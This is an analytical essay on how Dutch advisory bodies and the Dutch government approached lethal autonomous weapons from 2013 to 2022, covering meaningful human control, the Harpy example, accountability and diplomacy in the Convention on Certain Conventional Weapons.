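# The Netherlands and lethal autonomous weapons: the AIV/CAVV advice and Dutch diplomacy at the United Nations

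## The advisers, the law and the Dutch position before the 2015 report

Lethal autonomous weapons select and attack targets without human intervention once people have deployed them. States disagree about which existing systems fit this definition. From 2013 the Dutch government had to decide whether its own forces could use such weapons, whether the existing law of war was enough to govern them, and what to argue for abroad. It put these questions to two advisory bodies, the AIV and the CAVV. In 2015 they answered that autonomous weapons were acceptable under meaningful human control and needed no new law. In 2021 they called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons and regulation of the rest, and the government adopted this position as policy in June 2022. The Dutch position came to matter at the United Nations because a Dutch ambassador later chaired the expert group there that drafted elements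 of an international instrument.

### The two advisory bodies

The AIV, or Advisory Council on International Affairs, advises the Dutch government and parliament on foreign affairs, defence, trade and development cooperation. Its chair in 2015 was Jaap de Hoop Scheffer, a former secretary general of NATO. The CAVV, or Advisory Committee on Issues of Public International Law, is an independent committee that advises them on public international law. Six of the nine CAVV members listed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), the two bodies' first joint report on the subject, were professors. The king appoints CAVV members by royal decree for four-year terms, as in a reappointment published in the government gazette in January (Staatscourant, 2026). Looking back on 2012 to 2016, the CAVV observed that new technology had taken up more of its work than before, and that it had faced questions nobody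 had yet answered at length.

Article 24 of the Framework Act on Advisory Bodies, in the Eerste Kamer's *Kaderwet adviescolleges*, requires a minister who requested policy advice from such a body to give both houses of parliament a position on it within three months. The minister must explain any delay, but may reject the advice.

Ministers disputed some of their advisers' points without rejecting the advice outright. *Brief van de Ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (Timmermans and Hennis-Plasschaert, 2013), the foreign and defence ministers' September 2013 reply to CAVV advice on armed drones, accepted the main conclusion but disputed a point of theory. The CAVV held that where the law of war and human rights law conflict, the law of war prevails, because states designed it for hostilities. The ministers replied that whichever provision fits the case more closely should prevail,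 and that this could sometimes be a provision from another body of law. In June 2022 the Dutch government corrected its advisers in a footnote, saying that "lethal autonomous weapon systems", as diplomats use the term, are not necessarily fully autonomous.

### The law a weapon has to meet

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, places three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack.

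Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military targets and must be able to tell them from civilians and civilian objects. A civilian who joins the fighting is a lawful target while he takes part, but one who fires a gun into the air at a wedding is not.

Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Destroying an apartment block full of people to kill one sniper on the roof would fail this test. The AIV and CAVV explain that the standard is that of a reasonable commander who weighs the harm against the advantage in good faith, using the information available at the time.

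The principle of precaution requires attackers to keep checking throughout an attack. They must verify the target, choose the weapon and timing so as to spare civilians, warn the population where they can, and break off the attack if the situation changes. If a bus pulls up beside the ammunition truck they are targeting, for example, they have to reconsider.

A rifleman can make these judgements as he fires, but when a weapon searches for its own targets, a person has to make them earlier, without fully knowing the area or what will happen there while the weapon operates. Much of the later Dutch argument is about whether judgements made this way are good enough.

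Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon or method of warfare to determine, before using it, whether international law permits it. In the Netherlands, the defence ministry's Advisory Committee on International Law and the Use of Conventional Weapons (AIRCW) carries out this Article 36 review. The ministry created the committee in May 1978, re-established it in 2007 and reorganised it by decree in 2014 (Staatscourant, *Besluit houdende instelling van de Adviescommissie Internationaal Recht en Conventioneel Wapengebruik*, 2014). The Commander of the Armed Forces chairs it, with the ministry's director of legal affairs as deputy. The other members are the heads of policy, materiel and military healthcare. The committee's advice to the minister must be unanimous.

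A working group of officials does the expert work. The decree's explanatory note requires procurement staff to consult the group twice, first when they draw up a requirement and again when they choose a particular product, before they ask any manufacturer for a quotation. One reason for consulting this early is that changing or cancelling a purchase late can lead to claims for damages.

So the people who buy and use the weapons also judge whether they are lawful. Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, the defence minister who signed the decree, presented this as a strength, arguing that officials of that rank can make sure the ministry acts on the outcome. She acknowledged that the committee had issued only a limited number of opinions. Its remit formally covers new tactics and doctrine too, but in practice a doctrine board and commanders' own legal advisers dealt with those.

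At a UN weapons meeting in Geneva in November 2015, the Dutch delegation was among those that raised national legal reviews of weapons as a possible tool. *Bombing, burning, and killer robots*, a report on the meeting by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records two objections. The International Committee of the Red Cross thought that questions about the human role in taking life were too deep to leave to national reviews alone. Article 36, a British NGO named after the treaty provision, saw no evidence that legal reviews had prevented the development of specific weapons.

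### The CCW, and how autonomous weapons reached it

That Geneva meeting was the annual gathering of the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, or CCW. The treaty covers conventional weapons that cause excessive injury or strike civilians and soldiers alike. Its main text contains only general provisions, such as those on ratification and entry into force. The restrictions are in five protocols, on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war.

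Autonomous weapons would need a sixth protocol. Mary Wareham coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of NGOs that wants a ban. In *Report on Activities*, Wareham (2015) counted 121 parties to the convention and described the usual route to a new protocol. The parties first create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), open to all interested states. If its work goes well, they adopt a mandate to negotiate and then negotiate the protocol.

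The parties take these decisions by consensus, so a single state can block the next mandate, or a phrase in it, and the others must settle for what it will accept. In November 2015 the Netherlands and at least ten other states wanted to move to more formal talks, for instance in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). Russia called that premature because, in its view, the technology was still "virtual" and had no working models. The parties settled on a third informal week of talks, much like the previous two, and allowed the experts to agree on recommendations by consensus.

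States that lose patience can negotiate somewhere else, as they did over anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. The Dutch government told parliament in 2022 that the consensus rule was adding to calls to do the same for autonomous weapons. But a treaty does not bind states that stay out of it, and the states that object may be the ones with the weapons.

The subject reached the CCW through the UN Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, presented a report to the Council on 30 May 2013 about what he called lethal autonomous robotics. He believed that weapons which select and attack their own targets violate human dignity. According to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Brief van de Minister van Defensie* (2013), he asked states for a moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring, transferring and using them until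 an international framework was in place. He also wanted the UN's human rights commissioner to set up a high-level panel, and states to review their weapons strictly and be as open as possible about the results. He did not rule out that some autonomous systems, chiefly defensive ones, could comply with humanitarian law.

Governments responded quickly. Wareham lists 44 states that first spoke on the issue in a multilateral forum in 2013, including the Netherlands on 29 October. In November the CCW's parties agreed to hold a meeting of experts the following year, and the Dutch Ministry of Defence credited the decision partly to the Netherlands. Delegations from 87 countries attended the meeting in Geneva from 13 to 16 May 2014, and delegations from 90 attended a second in April 2015. Both meetings were informal discussions with no power to negotiate.

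### Where "meaningful human control" came from

The phrase at the centre of the Dutch debate, "meaningful human control", came from the NGO Article 36, which brought it to the first of these meetings. *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* recounts how, on the opening day, the organisation urged states to focus on the need for such control over individual attacks. This was partly a tactical choice, because a debate about advanced future technology would concern the few states able to build it, whereas every state has a stake in how people control weapons.

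The organisation Article 36 also argued that humanitarian law and human rights law both rest on principles of humanity, and that these require a human being to deliberate morally over each attack. It concluded that weapons that leave no room for this should be illegal and that a new treaty should make that explicit. According to the AIV and CAVV, the organisation also held that control shrinks and the risk to civilians grows when a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with a broader target description, or among more people and objects that might match that description.

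Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland spoke strongly for human control over individual attacks at the 2014 meeting. By the opening debate of April 2015, Wareham listed 18 states, including the Netherlands, with an interest in the concept of meaningful human control. The states had no common definition of it, which probably helped it gain support, because a government could endorse it without saying which weapons it would have to give up.

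The United States and Israel resisted the concept. In November 2015 the American delegation called it "too narrow" and tantamount to a ban on autonomous weapons. The delegation preferred to speak of human judgment, in line with a 2012 Pentagon policy that requires "appropriate levels" of it over the use of force. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding to send a weapon into an area where it will find its own targets, but such a weapon is much harder to reconcile with the control over each individual attack that Article 36 wanted. Israel objected that the concept was vague, as France had that April. Israel also had its own reasons to keep the question open, since it argued that careful use of autonomous weapons might even improve compliance with humanitarian law. At the April meeting, the United States and Israel were the only states to say explicitly that they might acquire fully autonomous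 weapons.

The Americans had read the phrase "meaningful human control" correctly, at least as its keenest supporters meant it. Wareham wrote that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots saw a duty of meaningful human control and a ban on fully autonomous weapons as achieving the same result, the first through a positive obligation and the second through a negative one. Article 36 gave Washington a better reply. According to Reaching Critical Will, it pointed out that the sceptics also promised to keep their weapons under human control at all times, and asked them to explain what that control consisted of.

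### What the Dutch government had already said

Dutch policy on autonomous weapons began with drones. In January 2013 the foreign minister, Timmermans (2013), asked the CAVV about the lawfulness of using force with armed drones, inside and outside armed conflict. The CAVV's report, *Armed drones* (2013), also considered whether states needed new law and concluded that they did not. It found that armed drones were not prohibited weapons and that their use was subject to the same rules as that of any other weapon. In September 2013 Timmermans and Hennis-Plasschaert agreed with this conclusion, comparing drones with fighter aircraft and artillery.

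The CAVV had added that the same legal framework applied to any weapon system, "whether or not it is wholly or partly autonomous". Dutch policy drew on this sentence for years. An armed drone of that period had a human operator who chose the target, so it was easy to identify the person with the legal duties. It is fair to say that the same rules apply to a weapon without such an operator, but the sentence does not settle whether anyone can use that weapon and still follow them. The CAVV did not need to answer that question in a report on drones.

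Hennis-Plasschaert came close to conceding this two months later. During the defence budget debate of November 2013, Bram van Ojik, a member of parliament for the green party GroenLinks, raised Heyns's report on "killer robots", and she promised a written response. In her letter of 26 November, also written on behalf of the foreign minister, she said she understood the concern and acknowledged that it was an open question whether forces could use such systems in keeping with humanitarian law. She wrote that the Dutch forces were not working on lethal autonomous robotics and had no plans to, and that existing law applied in full. The cabinet endorsed Heyns's recommendation on weapons reviews, offered to share the AIRCW's experience with other countries, and was willing to contribute to his high-level panel.

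She did not say plainly whether she supported the moratorium. She wrote that robotic weapons are hard to regulate because the line between military and civilian technology is often unclear, and that clear definitions were still missing. The lack of an agreed definition also affects her assurance about the Dutch forces, because it left open whether the Netherlands had autonomous weapons in 2013. Its forces already had the Goalkeeper, a ship's gun used against incoming missiles, and the Patriot air defence system, both of which can operate largely automatically while an operator watches.

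The request to the AIV and the CAVV followed on 7 April 2015, six days before the second meeting of experts in Geneva. Hennis-Plasschaert signed it with Bert Koenders, by then foreign minister. They wrote that consensus seemed to be emerging on meaningful human control as a test of whether a weapon meets ethical norms, but that opinions on its meaning differed widely. They asked five questions, in substance these:

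1. What role can autonomous weapons, and autonomous functions within other weapons, play in military action now and in the future?
2. How might accountability for the use of these weapons change in the light of the ethical issues, and how could meaningful human control or some other concept help?
3. Does the debate on autonomous weapons give cause to add to or amend the CAVV's 2013 position that the same law covers every weapon?
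4. What do the advisers think of Heyns's call for a moratorium on the development of fully autonomous weapons?
5. How can the Netherlands best contribute to the international debate?

The Dutch text of the second question has "betekenisvolle menselijke interventie" (meaningful human intervention) where the English translation has "control". Intervention suggests that a person can step in, while control could mean much more than that, or something that happens much earlier. The advisers chose "controle" for the Dutch title of their report. In the third question, the government invited the CAVV to reconsider what it had written two years earlier, in a joint committee that drew half its members from the CAVV. In the fourth, the ministers passed on the question that Hennis-Plasschaert had left open in 2013.

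## The 2015 advice: autonomous weapons allowed under meaningful human control

A joint committee of eight, chaired by the retired lieutenant general Marcel Urlings, wrote the answer to the ministers' five questions, and the AIV and the CAVV adopted it in October 2015. The two bodies advised that autonomous weapons had a place in a technologically advanced Dutch military, provided the weapons remained under meaningful human control. Labour Party (PvdA) MPs later asked whether "autonomous" did not simply mean "without meaningful human control". Under the advisers' definitions it did not, and most of the later argument was about those definitions.

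### What counts as autonomous

The AIV and CAVV looked only at a weapon's "critical functions", selecting a target and attacking it. The ability to refuel itself in the air therefore does not make an aircraft an autonomous weapon. They adopted a common division of weapons into three categories, based on where the human is in the decision-making "loop".

With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon carries out the attack, as guided munitions have done for decades. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects individual targets itself while an operator watches and can intervene, as with the Goalkeeper and the Patriot. The advisers conceded that such engagements can happen too fast for the operator to prevent a mistaken attack, though the operator can still shut the system down afterwards. With the human out of the loop, the weapon selects its own targets and nobody can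 halt the attack.

The advisers counted only this last kind of weapon as autonomous. They defined an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets matching preset criteria without human intervention, after people have decided to deploy it knowing that they cannot stop an attack once it has begun.

This definition let the ministers tell parliament in May 2016 that the Netherlands had no autonomous weapons and no plans to get any. The Netherlands did not always use the term so strictly. According to *Keeping Control* (Kayser and Denk, 2017), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, the Netherlands considers the Goalkeeper and the Patriot to be autonomous weapons already in use.

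The advisers' main example was the Harpy, an Israeli unmanned aircraft that flies a search pattern over a designated area and attacks enemy radar installations that meet certain criteria. Its operators know what type of target it will look for, where and for how long, but not which radar it will hit.

### The wider loop

In most of the debate, the "loop" meant selecting and attacking a target. The advisers called this the narrow loop and argued for a wider one covering the whole targeting process, from setting objectives to assessing results. Before a weapon like the Harpy starts searching, people have decided what they want to achieve, what kind of target to attack, and which weapon to use. In the advisers' view, the weapon makes no decisions because it only follows human rules in response to signals from its sensors.

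NATO divides targeting into six phases, and the advisers added a table of the legal duties that arise in each. The table is easy to apply to the Harpy, although the advisers did not do so themselves. Suppose a commander wants to fly aircraft over a stretch of coast that enemy radars cover.

1. **End state and commander's objectives.** The commander decides to put the air defences along the coast out of action. This aim has to fit the mandate and the law of war.
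2. **Target development and prioritisation.** Staff establish that the radars are military objectives. They also list what nobody may strike, such as hospitals and embassies.
3. **Capabilities analysis.** Staff compare the weapons that could do the job, the Harpy among them, and consider the risk to their own troops and to protected people.
4. **Commander's decision and force assignment.** The commander studies a detailed estimate of the collateral damage and chooses the Harpy.
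5. **Mission planning and force execution.** Planners settle the search area, the duration and the criteria, and try to allow for unexpected events. Someone activates the Harpy, which then finds a radar that fits and attacks it.
6. **Assessment.** People establish what the Harpy hit, what other damage it did, and whether the attack was lawful.

Nobody picks the specific radar that the Harpy destroys. The advisers still consider the weapon to be under human control, because people have decided to destroy radars of this type, in this area and during this period, and have judged that doing so is lawful. The decision to attack one particular radar is "implicit in the decisions to deploy and activate" the weapon.

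This puts a heavy burden on the commander. He must know how likely the weapon is to misread a signal, whether the criteria could produce false targets, and whether civilians are in the area. If the weapon does not suit the situation, he should not deploy it.

The Harpy is also a favourable example because enemy radars are military equipment that a planner can describe fairly narrowly. The advisers took a harder case from the NGO Article 36, in which a weapon that recognises vehicles by their heat and shape might attack a school bus in a populated area.

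The AIV and CAVV expected few lawful uses for autonomous weapons. They thought it would be at least ten years before any weapon could apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution by itself, so people would have to be almost certain beforehand that an attack would not break those rules. Such certainty is easiest to reach on the high seas, under water, in the air or in thinly populated areas. They also found that lethal force by an autonomous weapon in police work would almost always conflict with human rights law.

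### What the control consists of

The advisers took their account of meaningful human control from a working paper that Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre published in March 2015 at the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank. The account has three components. People make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the use of force lawful. The weapon's makers have designed and tested it for realistic conditions, and the people who use it are properly trained.

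The advice does not require anyone to approve individual targets. The NGO Article 36 wanted human control over each attack, and another NGO, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, wanted commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of quickly aborting the attack. The advisers replied that people have fought without a perfect view of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that only modern weapons can be redirected or called off. They did set a lower limit, saying that an operator who presses a button whenever it lights up, and knows nothing else, does not have meaningful control.

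The catapult comparison is a good response to the demand for full awareness, but a poor response to the demand for a way to abort. A catapult's stone lands within seconds, so little can change after launch, whereas a weapon that searches an area leaves much more time for things to go wrong.

The advisers also considered "judgment" and "predictability" as alternatives to "meaningful human control". They held that control always includes judgment, but that a person can exercise judgment without having control, and that the word suggests supervision. The predictability of a weapon and its surroundings matters a great deal to a commander, but they saw it as only one aspect of control. They also favoured "meaningful human control" because states seemed to be converging on it.

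The advisers kept the campaigners' term "meaningful human control" but dropped the requirement that humans control individual attacks. This put them close to the American position. In their view, a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon judges that he can give up further direct control over selecting and attacking targets.

### Who answers for a mistake

Human Rights Watch had argued in April 2015 that nobody could be held responsible for the mistakes of a weapon that chooses its own targets. The advisers thought that accountability would instead move from the soldier who selects a target to the commander who decides to deploy the weapon, and possibly to the person who activates it.

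They based this largely on recklessness. Under Dutch criminal law, a commander is liable for a war crime if he knowingly accepts a substantial risk that his actions will lead to it. He might accept such a risk by using a weapon in a situation it was not developed for, or by leaving it to badly trained operators. He also cannot plead that a complex weapon did something unforeseeable, because its complexity was already a reason for restraint.

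Two of the advisers' findings weaken their conclusion that there is no accountability gap. Military superiors can be liable for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, but only when their subordinates are human, since nobody can punish a machine. And on the prevailing reading of its statute, the International Criminal Court cannot convict a commander who merely accepted the risk of a war crime. The advisers acknowledged that this would be a gap, but pointed out that the court could read its statute differently and that every national legal system covers recklessness in some form. National law helps only if the commander's own state, or another with jurisdiction, is willing to prosecute.

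### Why no moratorium and no new law

The advisers used the term "fully autonomous weapon" only for a system far more autonomous than the Harpy, one that would carry out the entire targeting process itself, from formulating the military objective to choosing when and where it was deployed. They thought it unlikely that anyone would develop such a weapon in the next few decades and could not see why a state would want to. But they accepted that control might erode gradually in the long term, as systems became more complex or learned to change their own rules. They held that nobody should use a weapon after losing meaningful control over it.

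This forecast and the one in the open letter of July 2015 could both be right, although they seem to clash. The letter's signatories, more than a thousand scientists and entrepreneurs, called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control and expected such weapons to be feasible within years. They were thinking of machines that find and attack people or objects, while the advisers were thinking of machines that plan their own operations.

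The advisers thought the moratorium Heyns had called for would not be useful. They expected people to keep control of the weapons for at least ten years, which left enough opportunity to use them lawfully, and they thought Article 36 reviews could identify those that were unlawful. Heyns had also moved closer to their position. In April 2015 he said that autonomous weapons could and should be used in armed conflict as long as they remained good tools under meaningful human control.

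A moratorium was not feasible either. Much of the technology comes from civilian industry and has civilian uses, so it is hard to say which software is part of a weapon. Inspectors can look for uranium or plutonium, but to find forbidden code they would have to search civilian companies as well as military ones, and few governments would welcome that. States also had not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons, so the advisers asked, "a moratorium on what?" Only five states had supported a moratorium or a ban at the April 2015 meeting: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan.

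The argument from definitions is the weakest of these, because the ministers had asked about fully autonomous weapons and the advisers had just defined them. The problem of verification is more serious. The lack of support was real in 2015, but it did not last. By August 2017, Kayser and Denk counted 19 states in favour of a ban.

The advisers also saw no need for new law on meaningful human control, which in their view already followed from existing law and from practices such as the targeting process. They wanted an interpretative guide, preferably drawn up within the CCW, to explain how existing law applies to autonomous weapons and to collect good practice, for instance on the role of human control in weapons reviews. The guide would not be binding, but writing it might help states agree on what the concept meant. Because the technology was changing quickly, the advisers recommended that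 the government review their advice in five years.

### The cabinet, PAX and parliament

Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert sent parliament the cabinet's response to the advice on 4 March 2016. They accepted the advice's definition of an autonomous weapon, its concept of the wider loop and its view that no new law was necessary. They ruled out developing or using fully autonomous weapons, but also rejected a moratorium on them. They promised that when the government bought weapons with autonomous functions, it would state explicitly that the defence ministry's review committee had examined them.

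The ministers also wrote that the International Committee of the Red Cross shared their view that a moratorium was not feasible. They corrected this in May, after the Netherlands Red Cross told them that the committee had made no statement on feasibility. The committee had said only that it was not calling for a moratorium at that time.

The advisers had consulted Miriam Struyk, programme director at PAX, which had helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. PAX (2015) was still very critical of the advice, and in November 2015 it called the wider loop a loophole. It objected that the advisers had placed control so early in the process that none remained over selecting and attacking targets, and that the advice gave readers the feeling that the problem was being defined away.

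PAX raised a more practical objection in *Killer robots* (April 2016). An attack that is lawful when the commander launches the weapon may be unlawful by the time it strikes, for example because an enemy tank has driven into a populated area, fleeing civilians have come close to it, or enemy troops have surrendered. PAX also asked who would limit the preset criteria. Could a weapon search for targets in one street or a whole country, for an hour or a month, and could its target be every man over 16?

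Members of parliament took up these points in written questions, which the lower house's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (Tweede Kamer, 2016) records with the ministers' replies of 30 May. The PvdA asked whether control in the wider loop was enough. GroenLinks wanted at least a human on the loop, and a debate on the principles involved before the Netherlands bought any autonomous weapon. The Socialist Party (SP) asked whether humans needed any control after deployment, and the social-liberal party D66 put PAX's objection to the ministers.

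The ministers stated the policy most clearly in their answer to the SP. They said that a weapon may in principle select and attack targets autonomously if its use is lawful and there is enough human control before and after the critical phase. They added that very few scenarios would meet the legal requirements with the technology of the time.

The AIV and CAVV replied to PAX's objection that the commander must consider beforehand how conditions might change, including whether there are enough safeguards to minimise the risk to civilians even if the situation changes quickly. If changes might affect the mission and make the weapon unsuitable, the commander does not use it.

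This answer is reasonable when the commander can foresee the change. But after he launches the Harpy, the enemy might drive a mobile radar into the grounds of a hospital. His estimate of the collateral damage would then be worthless, and nobody could break off the attack, despite the duty to do so when circumstances change. By the ministers' reasoning, he should have foreseen this and not launched the Harpy. A commander who took that seriously would hardly ever use such a weapon near civilians. Surrender is even harder to plan for, because the enemy decides when to surrender.

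Control after the attack adds little here. An assessment can show who was at fault and improve the next attack, but it comes too late to protect the people in the hospital.

The ministers could have turned their caution into rules, such as a maximum duration or a ban on use in towns. The SP asked them where meaningful control ended and requested an example if possible. They replied that they could not give an exact limit because every situation was different, and they gave no example. Civilians therefore had to rely on the foresight of individual commanders, including commanders in other countries' forces, who were not bound by Dutch policy.

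D66 also asked whether people should always be able to intervene while an autonomous weapon is in use. The ministers said no, because by their definition nobody could. They were explaining what the term means, but D66 had asked whether such a weapon was acceptable.

Human supervision, the solution GroenLinks preferred, also has limits. An operator may not be able to stop a mistaken attack in time, as the advisers had noted about defensive systems such as the Goalkeeper. Supervision also requires a connection with the weapon, and militaries value autonomy partly because it works where communication fails. But if a slower weapon does have a connection, a supervisor could call it back when it is heading for a hospital.

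The ministers were less certain on this point than their policy suggests. They quoted a Red Cross statement that it was still unclear whether human control during development and deployment could make up for little or no control while the weapon selects and attacks targets. They said they understood this reservation and agreed that using such weapons in unpredictable or quickly changing situations carried great risks.

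GroenLinks also pointed out that states had banned chemical weapons even though they depend on dual-use technology. The ministers answered that chemical weapons involve equipment and substances from a few industries, whereas intelligent software is everywhere and much harder to put under export controls. They added that lethal autonomous weapons did not exist yet. Earlier in the same document, however, they had told the PvdA that their definition of an autonomous weapon deliberately included existing weapons, because studying control over these would show what future ones required.

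### A group to discuss, without a mandate to negotiate

In November 2015 the Netherlands called for a GGE, which it wanted to work out, among other things, what meaningful human control meant. It proposed the interpretative guide at the third informal meeting, in April 2016. Nearly all states at that meeting supported recommending a GGE to the CCW's Review Conference that December, and only China and Russia openly expressed reservations.

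The parties disagreed about the group's mandate. According to the ministers, the great majority, like the Netherlands, wanted it only to discuss the subject. Twelve states, including Algeria, Mexico and Pakistan, thought additional restrictions were necessary. The ministers did not want a mandate to negotiate a new protocol or any other restriction. They told parliament that because so much was still unclear, talks that started from restrictions would harm the dialogue on human control.

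## The 2021 advice and the government's support for a ban with regulation

In 2015 the AIV and the CAVV had recommended a review after five years, and on 30 June 2020 the foreign and defence ministers asked them for an update. According to the AIV's *Advisory request Autonomous weapon systems*, the ministers did so because robotics and artificial intelligence were progressing rapidly and the international talks had produced new insights. Their nine questions covered, among other things, arms control, the government's control over the technology and the risk that terrorists would use such weapons.

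The GGE that the Netherlands had called for began work in 2017 and agreed on eleven Guiding Principles in 2019. Under these, humanitarian law applies in full to autonomous weapons, humans remain responsible for their use, and states should consider the risk that terrorists will acquire them. The AIV and CAVV found the principles too broad, with no core standard for human control and no real rules. Their summary nevertheless overstated the principles by including a guarantee of "human control". Bruun reports in *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems* that most delegations still wanted that term in 2021, but Canada, Israel and the United States were among those opposed.

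The Dutch parliament was also pressing for rules. In 2019 it passed a motion by MP Sven Koopmans of the liberal party VVD, calling for a binding international instrument on new potential weapons of mass destruction, a category in which it included autonomous weapons. In May 2021, while the advisers were at work, *Initiatiefnota van het lid Belhaj over Autonome Wapensystemen*, by the D66 MP Salima Belhaj, proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons and an end to Dutch investment in technology for fully autonomous ones. The Dutch government (2021) reminded her that it expected the new advice that autumn. The advisers agreed with both MPs that explicit rules were lacking, but complained that neither had clearly separated fully autonomous weapons from semi-autonomous ones.

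The AIV and CAVV adopted their report, *The importance of regulation and investment*, on 3 December 2021. It was meant to help the government prepare for the CCW's Sixth Review Conference later that month, but the GGE's last session before the conference had already begun. The Dutch government (2022) told parliament in a letter of 15 March that the ministers had received the advice on 8 December. The ministers did not respond until 17 June 2022, more than six months later, although the law gives them three months.

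### A ban on some weapons and rules for the rest

The new committee, under the retired lieutenant general Jan Broeks, recommended a two-tier approach. States should ban fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. They should regulate semi-autonomous weapons, which have autonomous functions but which people can still keep under meaningful human control. (The advisers' own phrase, a "two-track approach", means something else: regulating semi-autonomous weapons while also investing in them.)

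The ban was the main change from 2015, though the advisers presented it as making existing law explicit. They argued that using a fully autonomous weapon is already unlawful, because the weapon cannot apply the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution, and no person controls it to apply them. They said states should write this into a CCW protocol that also forbids developing such weapons.

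States disagreed about whether humanitarian law already implies a ban. In Geneva in 2021, Austria, Brazil and the International Committee of the Red Cross argued that the law requires value judgements that people cannot delegate to machines. France, Japan, Russia and the United States replied that it does not explicitly require human involvement. If they are right, there may be no implicit ban to write down. A ban on development would go further beyond existing humanitarian law, which mostly governs how people fight rather than what they build.

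The advisers again rejected a moratorium, which by their count about 30 countries now supported. They gave much the same reasons as in 2015: dual-use technology and the lack of an agreed definition. Both problems would also affect a ban.

### Where the line falls

To describe how much a weapon does by itself, the advisers dropped the terms "in", "on" and "out of the loop", which they thought had not helped the international debate. They replaced them with a five-level scale by Noel Sharkey, which Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini had developed further:

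1. A person selects the targets and starts any attack.
2. The weapon suggests targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. The weapon selects targets, but a person must approve them before the attack.
4. The weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can abort the attack.
5. The weapon selects and attacks targets on the basis of goals that people set when they planned or activated the mission, with no further human involvement.

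The advisers considered level 5 fully autonomous and therefore unlawful. At the other levels some meaningful human control remains possible.

On this scale the Harpy, the radar-hunting aircraft from the 2015 advice, belongs at level 5, because people have no part in the attack after launch. But the advisers listed it as semi-autonomous, even though they kept their 2015 definition of an autonomous weapon, which they had illustrated with the Harpy.

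The 2021 advice took its distinction between partially and fully autonomous weapons from the ethics committee of the French defence ministry. A partially autonomous weapon cannot change its own criteria for attack or start using lethal force without human intervention. A fully autonomous weapon guides itself entirely and learns by itself. The Harpy cannot change its criteria, so it is partially autonomous if launching it counts as human intervention.

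The Harpy fits less easily into an American definition of semi-autonomous weapons quoted in *Legal Questions Related to the Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Boutin, 2021), a paper the advisers commissioned for their legal chapter. Under that definition, a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that a human operator has selected. Nobody selects the individual radar that the Harpy hits, so it would qualify only if all radars of one type in an area count as a specific group.

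The scope of the ban therefore depends on which part of the advice one follows. If it covers everything at level 5, it includes the Harpy, which Azerbaijan had during the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. The advisers would then have reversed their 2015 view that careful planning in the wider loop gives people enough control over such a weapon. If the ban follows the French scheme, it covers machines that learn their own rules of attack. The advisers wrote that existing systems can learn only to a limited degree, so this ban would take few weapons out of service, if any. It could still be useful, because states find it easier to give up a weapon before their forces depend on it.

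The narrower reading fits the rest of the advice better, which never suggests that anyone should give up the Harpy. The advice is inconsistent about other weapons too. It introduces the SGR-A1, a South Korean sentry gun, as a well-known lethal autonomous weapon system, its term for a fully autonomous weapon used to kill, but its list of terms describes the gun as semi-autonomous.

I think part of the difficulty is that control depends on how people use a weapon as well as on how it works.

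A Harpy that searches the open sea for ten minutes is under tighter control than one that circles over a port for hours, yet both have level 5 autonomy. In Geneva in 2021, several delegations doubted that states could base rules on levels of autonomy. According to Bruun, they were discussing a proposal inspired by France and Germany rather than the Dutch advice, but both divided weapons into fully and partially autonomous ones.

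### Control from design to use

For semi-autonomous weapons, the advisers wanted several people to share control over the weapon's whole life. Developers should design it so that operators understand what it is doing and do not trust it too readily. The state that buys it should test it and review its legality. Commanders then decide whether it suits an operation, and operators monitor it and override it where necessary. Control has to come earlier in this process when the weapon is more autonomous.

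Boutin gave a good reason for starting human control early. If a computer picks a target from millions of data points in a split second, the soldier who has to approve it has little to go on, and his approval may mean nothing. But early control is also open to PAX's objection that the wider loop was a loophole, because under the advisers' rule, the weapons that leave people the least to do during an attack are those that people control furthest in advance.

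The advisers partly answered this objection with criteria for the use of the weapon itself, drawn largely from work by the Red Cross and the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI. The table applies the criteria to two very different cases.

| Criterion | Missile defence at sea | Attack on people in a city |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An incoming missile, against which far-reaching autonomy may be acceptable | People, which calls for enough human control to prevent errors |
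| Duration | Seconds for each attack, though the system may stand ready for longer | Possibly hours, during which civilians can arrive |
| Area | The space around the ship | Streets and buildings, through which the targets move |
| Circumstances | Usually few civilians, though an airliner may pass | Many civilians, and opponents who hide among them or jam the connection |
| Human-machine interaction | A trained crew can watch the system and switch it off | An operator must see the surroundings and be able to intervene |

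The criteria allow a great deal of autonomy at sea and very little in cities. They give less guidance on cases in between, such as a weapon that searches for vehicles on a road outside a town, because the advisers set no specific limits on how long a weapon may operate or how large an area it may cover. They suggested that politicians could restrict a weapon in advance to use at sea, outside cities or for defence. The government could explain such choices in the letters it sends parliament before deploying forces abroad.

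Two of the criteria go well beyond the 2015 advice. Designers should make a weapon shut down if it operates for longer or over a larger area than planned. Operators should also be able to monitor it remotely and intervene, especially if it may kill. In 2016 the ministers had told D66 that people need not always be able to intervene. A Harpy that nobody can call back does not meet the new standard, even though the advisers classed it as a weapon that states may use.

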